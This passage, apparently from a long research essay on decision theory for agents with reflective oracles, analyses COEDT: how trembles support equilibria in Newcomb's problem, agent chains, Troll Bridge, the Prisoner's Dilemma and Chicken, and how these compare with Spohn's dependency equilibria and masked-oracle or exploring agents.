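| 2 | both boxes, empty | both boxes, full; or one box, empty |
| 3 | both boxes, full; or one box, empty | both boxes, empty |

Under both lists, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 in the first distribution. The agent evaluates taking both boxes with the second distribution, where that is worth $1,000 if the trembles are matched and $1,001,000 if they are independent.

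The ranked lists can be justified without mentioning mistakes. Blume and colleagues derive them from axioms about preferences by weakening the usual requirement that an agent completely ignore any possibility it considers infinitely less likely than another. With a suitable version of their axioms, the agent has defined beliefs conditional on every possible event and never chooses an option that is worse than another in some cases and better in none.

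But their theory assumes that we already know what each option would yield in each possible state of the world, much as the 2015 causal agent needed its designers to supply W(a). The tables in the lower ranks still contain the oracle's wrong answers. And the axioms allow the agent to rank unlikely possibilities in any order, so they give no reason to prefer either column of the table.

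## When do near-equilibria support a bad choice?

A conditional oracle compares only two options at a time, so a COEDT agent with three options has to make several queries. The oracle's answers to these queries can be wrong together, which can make the agent settle on a worse option.

### A chain of two-option agents

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor builds a three-option agent from two simpler ones. The first agent either takes option 1 or passes control to the second, which chooses between options 2 and 3. Both agents run the same code, but each receives its position as an extra input, so they can give different answers. Longer chains of agents handle more options.

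Each agent makes the usual two-option query. The second agent's program returns an answer even if the first agent has already stopped, but the answer then has no effect on the world. The oracle's estimate for each of the second agent's options therefore includes these cases.

Suppose the first agent can take 10 dollars or pass control to the second, which chooses between 5 and 15. If the second agent would take the 5, the first does better to take the 10. But then the second agent never gets control, so it has no incentive to prefer the 15. Some Nash equilibria of sequential games have this flaw.

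Taylor's theorem on the "5 and 10 and 15" problem states that COEDT always takes the 15. Let the three amounts have utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Under a fully mixed distribution, the second agent sometimes gets control. Picking the 15 then yields at least 1/2 and sometimes 1, while picking the 5 yields less than 1/2 on average, so the correct answer to the second agent's query is always the 15. Taylor then values passing at 1, which is better than the 1/2 from taking the 10.

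Taylor first wrote that fully mixed distributions protect chains from this problem. She later added a note that they sometimes don't, and gave a counterexample in a comment.

### The counterexample

Let stopping be worth 0, and let the second agent choose between 1/2 and 1. The best result is for the first agent to pass and the second to pick 1. Taylor noticed that passing and then picking 1/2 can also be an equilibrium. The following trembles support it:

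| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Probability if ε = 0.01 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | picks 1/2 | 1 − 4ε | 0.96 | 1/2 |
| passes | picks 1 | ε | 0.01 | 1 |
| stops | picks 1/2 | ε | 0.01 | 0 |
| stops | picks 1 | 2ε | 0.02 | 0 |

The second agent picks 1 with probability 3ε, but the first agent passes in only a third of those cases, so picking 1 looks worth 1/3. Picking 1/2 looks worth (1 − 4ε)/(2(1 − 3ε)), which is about 0.495 when ε is 0.01. So the correct answer to the second agent's query is to pick 1/2.

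For the first agent, passing is worth about 0.505 and stopping is worth 0, so the correct answer is to pass. Both correct answers match what the agents usually do, and this holds for every ε below 1/6. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution and the correct answers about it converge to the same outcome. We can fill in the other queries as we did for Newcomb's problem, so this outcome is reflective, even though the chain's payoff is 1/2 when it could have been 1.

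Let m be the proportion of the second agent's trembles in which the first agent also stops. Picking 1 then looks worth 1 − m, so the bad outcome survives whenever m is above 1/2. A smaller m is enough if stopping loses more. Suppose passing leads to 5 or 10 dollars and stopping loses 1,000. Then an m of only 1/200 makes picking the 10 look worse than picking the 5.

The same kind of correlation undermines the theorem about the 15 dollars. Suppose the first agent usually takes the 10 and the second agent's usual answer is the 15, but in the rare cases where the first agent passes, the second picks the 5 twice as often as the 15. Passing then looks worth 1/3, so the first agent's correct answer is to take the 10. The second agent's correct answer is still the 15, so this outcome is reflective too. Taylor's proof calculates the value of passing from the second agent's correct answer, but the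 definition uses the fully mixed distribution, where the second agent still trembles and may do so mostly when the first agent does. The theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption about how trembles are related.

### Irrational threats

Taylor summed up the counterexample by saying that "irrational threats" can matter to COEDT even though they have probability zero. The second agent chooses as if the first had threatened to stop whenever the second picks 1. Carrying out this threat would be irrational, because the first agent would get 0 instead of 1. Neither agent actually makes a threat, and the first doesn't observe the second's choice; the two answers are just wrong together in some of the tables.

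Passing and then picking 1/2 isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because the second agent gains by switching to 1 if the first agent's choice is held fixed. By the 2015 theorem, CDT agents with an ordinary reflective oracle play Nash equilibria, so they would avoid this outcome.

The same table of trembles applies whether the two choices are made by parts of one agent, by one agent on Monday and Tuesday, or by two people with identical goals. Taylor therefore considered this a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games where all players receive the same payoff. Sharing goals doesn't help, because the second agent's estimate depends on what the first does when the oracle has erred.

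A comment on *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* compares this to the folk theorems of game theory, which show that players in a repeated game can sustain many outcomes, including very bad ones, by punishing anyone who departs from them. Even players with identical goals can get stuck in a bad outcome this way. The commenter thought that COEDT might have its own folk theorem, but noted a complication. When a player conditions on its own probability-zero action, in some of the resulting cases the other players are punishing it, and in some it is punishing another player. It may therefore be impossible to threaten every player with the maximum punishment at once.

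The comment also observes that COEDT guarantees an estimate for each action, but not that agents behave sanely in the cases behind the estimate. The commenter wanted beliefs under which no agent takes a strictly dominated action, even after conditioning on any group of agents avoiding such actions. An action is strictly dominated if every possible result of taking it is worse than every possible result of not taking it. COEDT doesn't provide these beliefs, though the commenter hoped a similar construction might.

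### One query for all the options

A natural first repair is for the second agent to condition on having received control. In Taylor's counterexample, it would then compare exactly 1 with exactly 1/2 and pick 1. The repair doesn't help in the 10-dollar case, where the second agent already gives the right answer and the first declines to pass because of how the second trembles.

Taylor suggested letting a query return more than two results, so that one agent can choose among all three options directly. A single table entry then contains "stop", "1/2" or "1". The estimates for these options are exactly 0, 1/2 and 1 under every fully mixed distribution, so the agent always picks 1. There is no second answer that could be wrong at the same time.

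In a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a reader proposed a two-argument oracle that returns the best action directly, which is in effect such a query. The reader suggested it as a more elegant definition, but it also removes the need for a chain. The existence argument from noise still works for such queries. With noise, every action that some table allows has positive probability, so there is always at least one best action, and the oracle may randomise among ties.

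Neither design is enough when the choices occur at different times or belong to different players, because each choice is still a separate query. An agent could instead choose a whole plan with one query, then repeat that query at each later decision to look up what to do. For ten yes-or-no decisions, it would have to choose among 1,024 plans, or more if later decisions depend on what it observes. A team could do the same if all its members made an identical query. But if one member phrased the question differently, it would read a different entry in the table, and the two entries could again be wrong together.

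### Making costly mistakes rarer

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) refines Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium by requiring a player's worse mistakes to be much rarer than its less bad ones. If one mistake loses the player a dollar and another loses a hundred, the hundred-dollar mistake can be at most a small fraction as likely as the one-dollar mistake. This fraction goes to zero along the sequence of trembles.

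Each agent in Taylor's chain has only one possible mistake, so there are no two mistakes by the same agent for Myerson's requirement to compare. In the counterexample, the first two agents each err with probability 3ε, which the requirement allows. Proper equilibrium does exclude passing and then picking 1/2, but only because Myerson, like Selten, starts from Nash equilibria and gives the players independent trembles.

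We could apply the requirement to combinations of answers instead. Stopping while the second agent picks 1 is worse than passing while it picks 1, so the first combination would have to be much rarer. Picking 1 would then seem to be worth almost 1, and the counterexample would no longer work.

But no reflective distribution satisfies this stronger rule in Newcomb's problem when the predictor makes its own query. The agent does best by taking both boxes when the opaque box is full, so the rule gives this combination almost all the probability. The correct prediction is then that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor should leave the opaque box empty. The rule amounts to assuming that the oracle's errors usually favor the agent.

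### Independent trembles

Another fix is to require the answers to distinct queries to be statistically independent in every near-equilibrium. Suppose the first agent stops with probability a, whatever the second agent picks. Picking 1 is then worth 1 − a and picking 1/2 is worth (1 − a)/2. Picking 1 is always worth twice as much, so the second agent picks 1 under every reflective distribution.

Independence also repairs the theorem about the 15 dollars. The second agent's correct answer is the 15, so its probability of picking the 5 goes to zero along any sequence converging to a reflective distribution. With independent trembles, that probability also goes to zero conditional on the first agent passing. The value of passing therefore approaches 1, as Taylor's proof requires.

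Reflective distributions still exist under this restriction. We can describe each distribution with independent answers by a list of probabilities, one per query. The possible lists form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem applies to them. The distributions themselves don't form a convex set, because an average of two distributions with independent answers may have correlated answers. Taylor already uses distributions of this kind, which she calls fully factorized, to prove that correct answers to all queries can coexist.

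Near-equilibria support a bad choice in Newcomb's problem with a separate query. Independent trembles always make taking both boxes look 1,000 dollars better, so the agent takes both under every reflective distribution and gets 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000.

| Trembles allowed | Chain with values 0, 1/2 and 1 | Newcomb's problem with a separate query |
|---|---|---|
| any | can settle on 1/2 or 1 | can settle on one box or both |
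| independent across queries | always gets 1 | always takes both boxes |

If the predictor instead repeats the agent's own query, the agent still takes one box.

No fixed amount of correlation would solve both problems for every choice of prizes. With the usual prizes, the agent takes one box if the prediction changes in more than one in 1,000 of its trembles, and the chain goes wrong only if m is above 1/2, so a value between these would handle both examples. But if the opaque box contains at most 1,500 dollars, taking one box is better only if the prediction changes in more than two thirds of the agent's trembles, and that much correlation lets the chain settle on 1/2.

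A designer could instead specify which queries may err together, allowing joint errors for predictors and forbidding them within a chain. But the definition of a conditional oracle contains only programs and queries, and doesn't distinguish predictors from other programs. The designer would have to supply by hand much of what the theory of counterfactuals was meant to provide.

Independence resembles an assumption that Demski (2018) calls implementability in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*. Implementability requires that when an agent randomises, only its choice of probabilities influences which action it takes. Together with his other assumptions, this makes CDT and EDT agree, which fits the result that independent trembles lead COEDT to take both boxes. Demski found implementability the hardest of his assumptions to accept. A reader of the first part of his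 argument objected that two copies of a deterministic agent, placed far apart and given the same information, act in perfect correlation even though neither action can cause the other.

Demski also asked why counterfactual beliefs about actions an agent never takes should equal the ones COEDT gives. One could argue that a CDT agent should likewise be a limit of agents that tremble, but Demski noted that this would need a justification, which he didn't have.

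### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent is better off crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. *Troll Bridge* credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat.

In the probabilistic version, the agent follows EDT with a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it gives probability zero. It is certain of everything it can prove, and it stays if crossing and staying look equally good. If the chicken rule makes the agent cross, the troll blows up the bridge. The agent can then reason as follows.

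1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent is certain of what it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing. It can't have crossed because crossing looked best, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

The agent has shown that the statement "crossing leads to −10" is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only a millionth of a unit. It is certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it doesn't weigh a small risk against a gain of 10.

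A commenter defended a version of this reasoning as sane. Someone replied with a comparison to chess, where to judge whether a move is foolish, you have to work out its consequences without assuming that only a fool would make it. The second agent in Taylor's counterexample has a similar fault, since it judges picking 1 mostly by cases where the first agent also blunders.

Experience doesn't solve the problem either. If the troll also punishes random exploration, an agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. A simpler learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts confident enough. *Troll Bridge* treats that case as less interesting because the result depends on the agent's initial expectations.

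Taylor asked whether a similar problem defeats COEDT and left the question open. *Troll Bridge* doesn't answer it either. Eisenstat's argument doesn't transfer directly, because a COEDT agent has no chicken rule and doesn't act on proofs. But a troll that can query the oracle can punish trembles.

The utilities can be rescaled so that crossing safely is worth 1, staying 1/2 and an explosion 0. If the troll blows up the bridge unless the oracle answers that the agent crosses with probability above 0.99, then always crossing is reflective, because small enough trembles leave the probability above 0.99. Always staying is reflective too, because an agent that crosses only by mistake usually gets blown up. So this agent, like the simple learning agent, doesn't inevitably stay.

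A stricter troll makes the bad choice inevitable. Suppose the troll asks the oracle whether a program that always returns 1 is more likely to return 1 than the agent is to cross, and blows up the bridge if the answer is yes. Under every fully mixed distribution the agent has some chance of staying, so the correct answer is always yes. The answer is still yes in the limits and their averages, so crossing always leads to an explosion and the agent always stays. With an ordinary reflective oracle, an EDT agent could be certain to cross. The two probabilities would then be equal, the oracle could answer no, and the agent would cross safely.

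This result is weaker than Eisenstat's because the COEDT agent is right that, with its oracle, the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It loses the better outcome because a conditional oracle has to treat certainty as the limit of near-certainty, and this troll punishes anything less than certainty.

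## What happens when several such agents play a game?

Taylor left open what equilibrium several COEDT agents would reach in a game. When each player has two moves, player i's program is the same single query as before, Aᵢ = O(Uᵢ, Aᵢ, Uᵢ, Nᵢ), where Uᵢ represents that player's payoff uᵢ. The players usually make different queries, but they read the answers from the same table, so their moves can be correlated. An equilibrium is therefore a probability distribution over outcomes, where an outcome is a combination of one move from each player.

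### When every outcome is possible

The equilibria are easiest to describe when every outcome has a positive probability. Such a distribution is a fully mixed conditional equilibrium if every player is indifferent among all their moves:

E(uᵢ given that i plays a) = E(uᵢ given that i plays b)

for every player i and all moves a and b. These expectations are conditional on the player's own move, so they include whatever that move reveals about the other players.

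Two theorems connect this definition to the oracle. If a reflective distribution gives every outcome a positive probability, the outcomes form a fully mixed conditional equilibrium. Conversely, for every fully mixed conditional equilibrium, some reflective distribution makes the agents play it.

To prove the first theorem, suppose that a player did better on average with one move than with another. Both moves have positive probability, so the oracle would have to recommend the better one with certainty. The player would then never make the worse move, which contradicts the assumption that every outcome is possible.

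For the second theorem, every outcome results from some table, so we can choose answer probabilities for the players' queries that match the equilibrium. The players are indifferent, so the two sides of each of these queries are equal and any answer is permitted. We can fill in the rest of the table as we did for Newcomb's problem. If a player has more than two moves and uses a chain of two-option agents, we must also ensure that answers with no effect on the player's move carry no information about the other players.

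With two players and two moves each, a distribution consists of four probabilities that add up to 1. We can picture it as a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are the four outcomes. Each player's indifference condition defines a surface, and the fully mixed equilibria are the points inside the tetrahedron where the two surfaces meet, which usually form a curve.

### When some outcomes have probability zero

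The boundary of the tetrahedron is harder to describe. A player who never makes some move doesn't have to be indifferent to it, but the oracle still has to compare it with the others, and that move's value depends on the trembles. The result can depend on how quickly one tremble shrinks relative to another and, with longer chains, on answers that have no effect in the limit.

For players with two moves each, the definition of a reflective distribution gives a usable test if we leave out the convex hull. A distribution over outcomes passes if some sequence of fully mixed distributions converges to it and, all along the sequence,

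- every player who uses both moves in the limit is exactly indifferent between them;
- no player who uses only one move in the limit strictly prefers the other.

In the Stag Hunt, for example, each player hunts either a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other player does, and the stag is worth 2 to each player if both hunt it but nothing to a player who hunts it alone. A player is indifferent between the two if the other player hunts the stag in half of the cases where the first one does. When both players are indifferent, the three outcomes in which somebody hunts the stag have the same probability k, which gives a line of equilibria with k between 0 and 1/3. Each player's expected payoff is 1 everywhere on this line, and at k = 0 both players always hunt hares.

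Both players always hunting the stag is a separate equilibrium at another corner. Near that corner, hunting the stag is worth almost 2 and hunting hares is worth 1, however the players tremble. The equilibrium at the hare corner is less robust, because it depends on the trembles. If the other player also hunts the stag in more than half of a player's trembles toward it, the stag looks better than the hare, so those trembles don't support hunting hares.

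In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose a driver who swerves always gets 4, and a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. A driver is indifferent if the other swerves 80 percent of the time when that driver goes straight. So if both go straight with probability k, each must go straight alone with probability 4k, and both swerve with probability 1 − 9k. These equilibria again form a line, and each driver's expected payoff is 4 everywhere on it. The two corners where one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves are also equilibria.

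The drivers could do slightly better if each independently went straight 10 percent of the time. Each would then expect 4.05, the most they can get by randomizing independently with the same probability. But given that a driver goes straight, the other swerves 90 percent of the time, so going straight is worth 4.5. The oracle would have to recommend going straight every time, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. A COEDT agent evaluates each move separately and doesn't consider what would happen if both drivers changed their probabilities together.

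### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. A player is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the other player's probability of cooperating is higher by exactly 1/2 when the first player cooperates than when the first player defects.

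This leaves two families of fully mixed equilibria, which Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, found while studying a closely related concept. In the first, both players cooperate with the same probability x. The joint probabilities are

- x(1 + x)/2 that both cooperate;
- x(1 − x)/2 that only the first cooperates, and the same that only the second does;
- (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 that both defect.

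Each player expects a payoff of 1 + x. At x = 0.5, for instance, the other player cooperates 75 percent of the time when a player cooperates and 25 percent of the time when that player defects, and both expect 1.5. In the second family, the players' probabilities of cooperating add up to 1, and each lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The player who cooperates more often gets less.

The first family ends at mutual defection when x = 0 and at mutual cooperation when x = 1, and both are equilibria for COEDT agents. We can also check mutual cooperation directly by adding matched trembles, which give joint defection a probability of ε and each outcome where only one player defects a probability of ε². When ε is small, cooperating is worth almost 2, while defecting is worth almost 1 because a player who defects has nearly always done so together with the other. With independent trembles, a player who defects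 can expect the other to cooperate as usual. The following table uses ε = 0.01 for the matched trembles and an independent 1 percent chance of error for each player in the other rows.

| Usual outcome | Trembles | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | matched | 2.00 | 1.02 | cooperate |
| both cooperate | independent | 1.98 | 2.98 | defect |
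| both defect | matched | 1.98 | 1.00 | cooperate |
| both defect | independent | 0.02 | 1.02 | defect |

The first and last rows support their usual outcomes. Near either outcome, a player does better by cooperating if the other player also changes their move in more than half of that player's trembles. But the definition of a reflective distribution allows any sequence of trembles, so it permits cooperation but does not require it. The result is definite only if both players run the same program and make the same query. In that case they read the same entry in the table and always make the same move, so they cooperate under every reflective distribution.

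If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, they are not in equilibrium. The cooperator gets 0 but would get at least 1 by defecting, whatever the other player did.

### Why a shared oracle isn't a mediator

CDT agents with Taylor's earlier correlated oracles play correlated equilibria. COEDT agents use a single random draw, but they have different information from the players in a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player their part in it. Each player can then work out how the others will probably move, and asks whether another move would be better if the others still moved that way. COEDT agents know the oracle distribution, but don't know which table was drawn. They therefore treat their own move as evidence about the table, and predict the other players' behavior differently for each move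 they consider.

Let p(t given a) be the probability that the others play t when player i plays a. Correlated equilibrium and COEDT both compare the average of uᵢ(a, t), weighted by p(t given a), with a value for an alternative move b. To get that value, correlated equilibrium averages uᵢ(b, t) using p(t given a), while COEDT uses p(t given b).

The version of Chicken above shows that neither concept includes the other.

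| Behaviour | Average payoff per driver | Correlated equilibrium? | COEDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both always swerve | 4 | no | yes |
| the first always goes straight, the second always swerves | 4.5 | yes | yes |
| a fair coin decides which of the two goes straight | 4.5 | yes | no |
| each independently goes straight 20 percent of the time | 4 | yes | yes |
| each independently goes straight 10 percent of the time | 4.05 | no | no |

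The fair coin works like a traffic light. A driver assigned to swerve knows that the other will go straight, so disobeying would cause a crash. But a COEDT agent compares an average payoff of 5 from going straight with an average of 4 from swerving, so the oracle has to recommend going straight. To take turns, the agents would need a public signal, and each would have to make a different query for each value of the signal.

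If both drivers always swerve, a driver with a mediator would go straight instead and get 5. COEDT agents can keep swerving because, in suitable near-equilibria, a driver who goes straight often meets another who does the same. Players can gain a lot from such dependence. Spohn gives the example of Hawk and Dove, a version of Chicken in which two doves get 6 each, a hawk gets 7 against a dove's 2, and two hawks get 0. The highest equal expected payoff is 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium, 21/4 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in one of his own equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, since defecting is better whatever the mediator recommends.

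### Evidential and dependency equilibria

Before COEDT, Taylor and the other participants at the 2015 Stanford workshop had already combined conditional expectations with limits. They defined an evidential equilibrium as a limit of approximate equilibria in which players maximise their utility conditional on their own moves. They showed that mutual cooperation is an evidential equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving mutual defection a small probability ε and mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε.

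A reader then pointed out that their definition seemed equivalent to a much simpler condition, which one could meet by giving a tiny probability to a convenient outcome for each deviation. The organisers agreed that the definition was probably wrong. Their first replacement allowed only fully mixed distributions in which every player maximises conditional utility, and limits of these. This is too strict, because players in such distributions are indifferent between their actions, so no limit of them can make the stag worth 2 and the hare 1. They withdrew this version too, and suggested looking for something closer to trembling-hand equilibrium.

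Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at Konstanz, had already worked out a similar idea. A distribution p over outcomes is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of strictly positive distributions p₁, p₂, ... converges to p and, for every player i, every move a that i makes with positive probability under p, and every other move b,

lim E(uᵢ given a) ≥ lim E(uᵢ given b),

where the expectations are taken under the distributions in the sequence.

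Spohn first had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper, but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense. If each player's move depends on the other's, the moves seem to cause each other. His answer in the paper is that a common cause can explain the dependence. The players' beliefs and desires cause their moves, and may have developed together, as they would in two criminals with a long shared career.

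For COEDT agents, the common cause is the table. However, when both agents always cooperate, their moves never vary, so there is no correlation for the table to explain. The correlation that supports cooperation appears only in the near-equilibria. In a longer paper also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus acknowledge a similar difficulty. They have no interpretation of the converging sequence as the players' beliefs, so they also define these equilibria with Popper functions and ranked lists of distributions, which directly describe beliefs about events of probability zero.

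### Which outcomes can be equilibria

Every finite game has a dependency equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues show that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than their security level, the most they can guarantee themselves with a single move. They also show that if an outcome is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium, then always playing that outcome is a dependency equilibrium too.

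The proof of the second result uses the existing equilibrium as a fallback. Suppose the players nearly always produce the better outcome and follow the existing equilibrium in the rare remaining cases. A player who makes a different move is then in the existing equilibrium, where no move is worth more than that equilibrium's average payoff. The better outcome gives the player at least that much, so the player can't gain by switching moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the fallback for mutual cooperation, which is why the matched trembles put most of their probability on mutual defection. The argument also works for COEDT agents with two moves each if the outcome is strictly better for everybody.

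An outcome can meet both players' security levels without being a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues describe a game with three moves for each player, in which the security levels are 0 and one outcome pays both players 2. That outcome fails because, however the players behave in the rest of the game, one of them has an alternative worth at least 2.5.

Dependency equilibria can also rest on what Taylor called irrational threats. In a small version of the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes either to split 4 dollars equally or to keep 3 and give the other player 1. If the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting is never in the second player's interest, but an equal split is still a dependency equilibrium if the second player would usually reject the unfair proposal in the probability-zero cases where the first player makes it. This agrees better with experiments,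 where people often propose a roughly equal split, than the only Nash equilibrium, in which the first player takes 3 dollars. But Spohn and colleagues note that every possible division would be an equilibrium in a fuller version of the game, so the concept doesn't predict fairness.

### How COEDT differs from dependency equilibrium

For fully mixed distributions the two concepts are the same, since both require indifference. They differ on the boundary, where some moves have probability zero. Spohn requires a player's move to be at least as good as the alternatives in the limit, whereas Taylor requires the oracle to recommend it all along the sequence. Kreps and Wilson's equilibria differ from Selten's in the same way. Spohn and colleagues noticed that their definition accepts moves that are worse than an alternative at every step and only equal to it in the limit. They suggested perhaps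 excluding such moves, but didn't pursue this.

When each player has two moves, every outcome distribution that COEDT agents can produce is a dependency equilibrium, but they cannot produce every dependency equilibrium. In the earlier game, two players get a dollar each only if both press a button. The outcome where neither presses is a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a dependency equilibrium. But pressing is strictly better under every fully mixed distribution, so COEDT agents always press.

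This extra strictness doesn't always lead players with identical goals to a good outcome. In the game Hi-Lo, both players get 2 if they both choose high, 1 if they both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Spohn and colleagues found a family of dependency equilibria in which the players always choose differently and get nothing. Whichever move a player makes, the other makes the opposite one, so neither move is better.

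COEDT rules out nearly all of this family, but not the equilibrium in which the players always choose differently and each is the one who chooses high half of the time. If each of the two mismatched outcomes has a probability of 48 percent, and both players choose high about 1.3 percent of the time and low about 2.7 percent, then each move is worth about 0.05 to each player. Adjusting these probabilities slightly makes the players exactly indifferent, and the payoffs fall to zero as the matching outcomes become rarer. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor asked whether COEDT has any optimality guarantee in games where all players receive the same payoff. It has none in general, since in Hi-Lo the agents can get 0 when they could have got 2.

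One could add a rule that players choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for every player. Spohn and colleagues observe that this rule would require players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose high in Hi-Lo. They don't defend it as part of rationality, and they regard choosing among equilibria as an even more pressing problem for their concept than for Nash's. A reflective oracle doesn't contain such a rule either.

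### Counting the equilibria

The set of equilibria grows quickly with the number of moves. Portakal and Sturmfels began to study it geometrically in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022). They multiply the indifference conditions by their denominators, as Taylor does when she compares conditional probabilities, and get polynomial equations. They call the set of solutions the Spohn variety. In a typical game with two players who have two moves each, the solutions form a curve. If each player has ten moves, they typically form an 81-dimensional set inside a 99-dimensional space of distributions. By contrast, a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria. The theorem about indifferent players implies that every solution that gives all outcomes a positive probability is also possible for COEDT agents.

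Recent work also deals with the boundary. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) considers a definition that requires the conditional payoffs of all moves to be equal in the limit. This excludes some ordinary Nash equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, for instance, two people want to attend a concert together, and the first gets 2 if they both choose Bach and 1 if they both choose Stravinsky. Always choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, but no tremble can make Stravinsky worth 2 to the first player. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) returns to Spohn's inequalities for this reason.

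Portakal and Windisch instead allow sequences that pass through points outside the tetrahedron, where some of the "probabilities" are negative or complex numbers. For typical games this brings back every Nash equilibrium. It also admits the two outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player cooperates alone, although that player gets less than their security level. Defecting looks equally bad to the lone cooperator only if one of the "probabilities" is negative. No one's actual beliefs contain negative or complex probabilities, so Spohn's definition is the better guide to what COEDT agents might do.

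A more restrictive concept would leave fewer equilibria to choose from. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria in which a graph on the players specifies who may depend on whom. Nash equilibria, where all players move independently, are one extreme, and dependency equilibria are the other. A similar restriction on conditional oracles would require someone to supply a graph specifying which players' answers may be wrong together.

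The dependence could also come from what the players have learned. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use reflective oracles to predict both their surroundings and their own actions. Each agent's prior favours worlds with short descriptions. A world with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, so each agent treats its own actions from the start as some evidence about what others will do. If the agents' priors include the true world, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. Experience can correct these beliefs for actions the agents keep taking, but not the beliefs that keep two COEDT agents cooperating, because those concern a defection that never happens.

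## How else can an agent with a reflective oracle define its counterfactuals?

To describe an option that the agent never takes, COEDT lets the oracle's whole table be slightly wrong. Before designing COEDT, Taylor tried the simpler approach of changing one answer and leaving the rest of the oracle alone.

### Overwriting one answer

The idea comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, before it takes any observation into account. As Soares and Fallenstein explain, when a CDT agent considers an option, it imagines changing only the physical output of its own hardware, while a UDT agent imagines changing the logical output of its algorithm, which also changes what every copy of the algorithm does.

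With a reflective oracle, the agent's whole program is a single query, so changing the program's output means changing the answer to that query. A masked oracle is a reflective oracle with one answer overwritten. Let W₁ and W₀ be the world run with masked oracles that always answer the agent's query with 1 and 0, respectively. The agent is again A = O(E, 1/2), and E compares W₁ with W₀ using the same formula as the 2015 CDT agent, but nobody has to supply the causal model W(a) by hand. In the 5-and-10 problem, E again returns 1 with probability 3/4, so the agent takes the 10.

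The masked agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor repeats the agent's query. The oracle normally answers the two queries independently, but under the mask both return the overwritten answer. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so E returns 1 with probability about 0.999. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

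These successes depend on the other program making exactly the same query. If the copy instead queries the oracle about E′, a trivially rewritten version of E, the mask doesn't affect that query. The agent therefore holds the copy's behaviour fixed, as a CDT agent would, and defects. A COEDT agent may also defect against a rewritten copy, but it cooperates under some reflective distributions.

The agent goes wrong in the same way on Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses O(A, 1/2) to ask whether the agent takes one box more than half the time. Overwriting the oracle's answer about E doesn't change its answer about A, so the agent expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes whatever the predictor does, and it takes both and gets $1,000.

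Both failures occur because a masked oracle need not be reflective. When the mask makes the agent certain to take one box, the oracle may still answer that the agent doesn't. COEDT's nearby distributions also contain false answers, but in those distributions an error about the agent can be correlated with the agent's choice.

The agent could replace O with another reflective oracle, O′, that gives the required answer and otherwise stays as close to O as possible, but such an oracle may not exist. For instance, if M always returns 1, no reflective oracle answers 0 to O(M, 1/2). The same problem can arise with the agent's own query. In the 5-and-10 problem, E returns 1 with probability 3/4, so any oracle that made the agent take the 5 would be wrong about E.

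Taylor suggested that one might be able to construct E so that a reflective replacement always exists. But if one reflective oracle makes the agent take the 10 and another makes it take the 5, reflectiveness alone can't prevent the agent from taking the 5, so a designer would need a further rule for choosing between the oracles. The ordinary EDT agent already has this problem, which is why it can get stuck on the 5. COEDT avoids it because near-equilibria don't have to be reflective.

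### Making the agent explore

Every option also keeps a positive probability if the agent actually takes each one occasionally. Nisan Stiennon worked out a design of this kind for agents with reflective oracles. With probability ε, a random draw replaces the agent's choice with an option picked uniformly at random. The payoff depends on the action and on a hidden state of the world, which is independent of the draw.

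Before it acts, the agent sees an observation that encodes both the hidden state and the draw, in a code it doesn't know. Its prior is a probability distribution over draws, observations, actions and payoffs. The prior is exactly right, even about the agent's own behaviour, and the reflective oracle resolves the circularity. The agent returns an estimate for each option and takes the option with the highest estimate, unless the draw overrides that choice.

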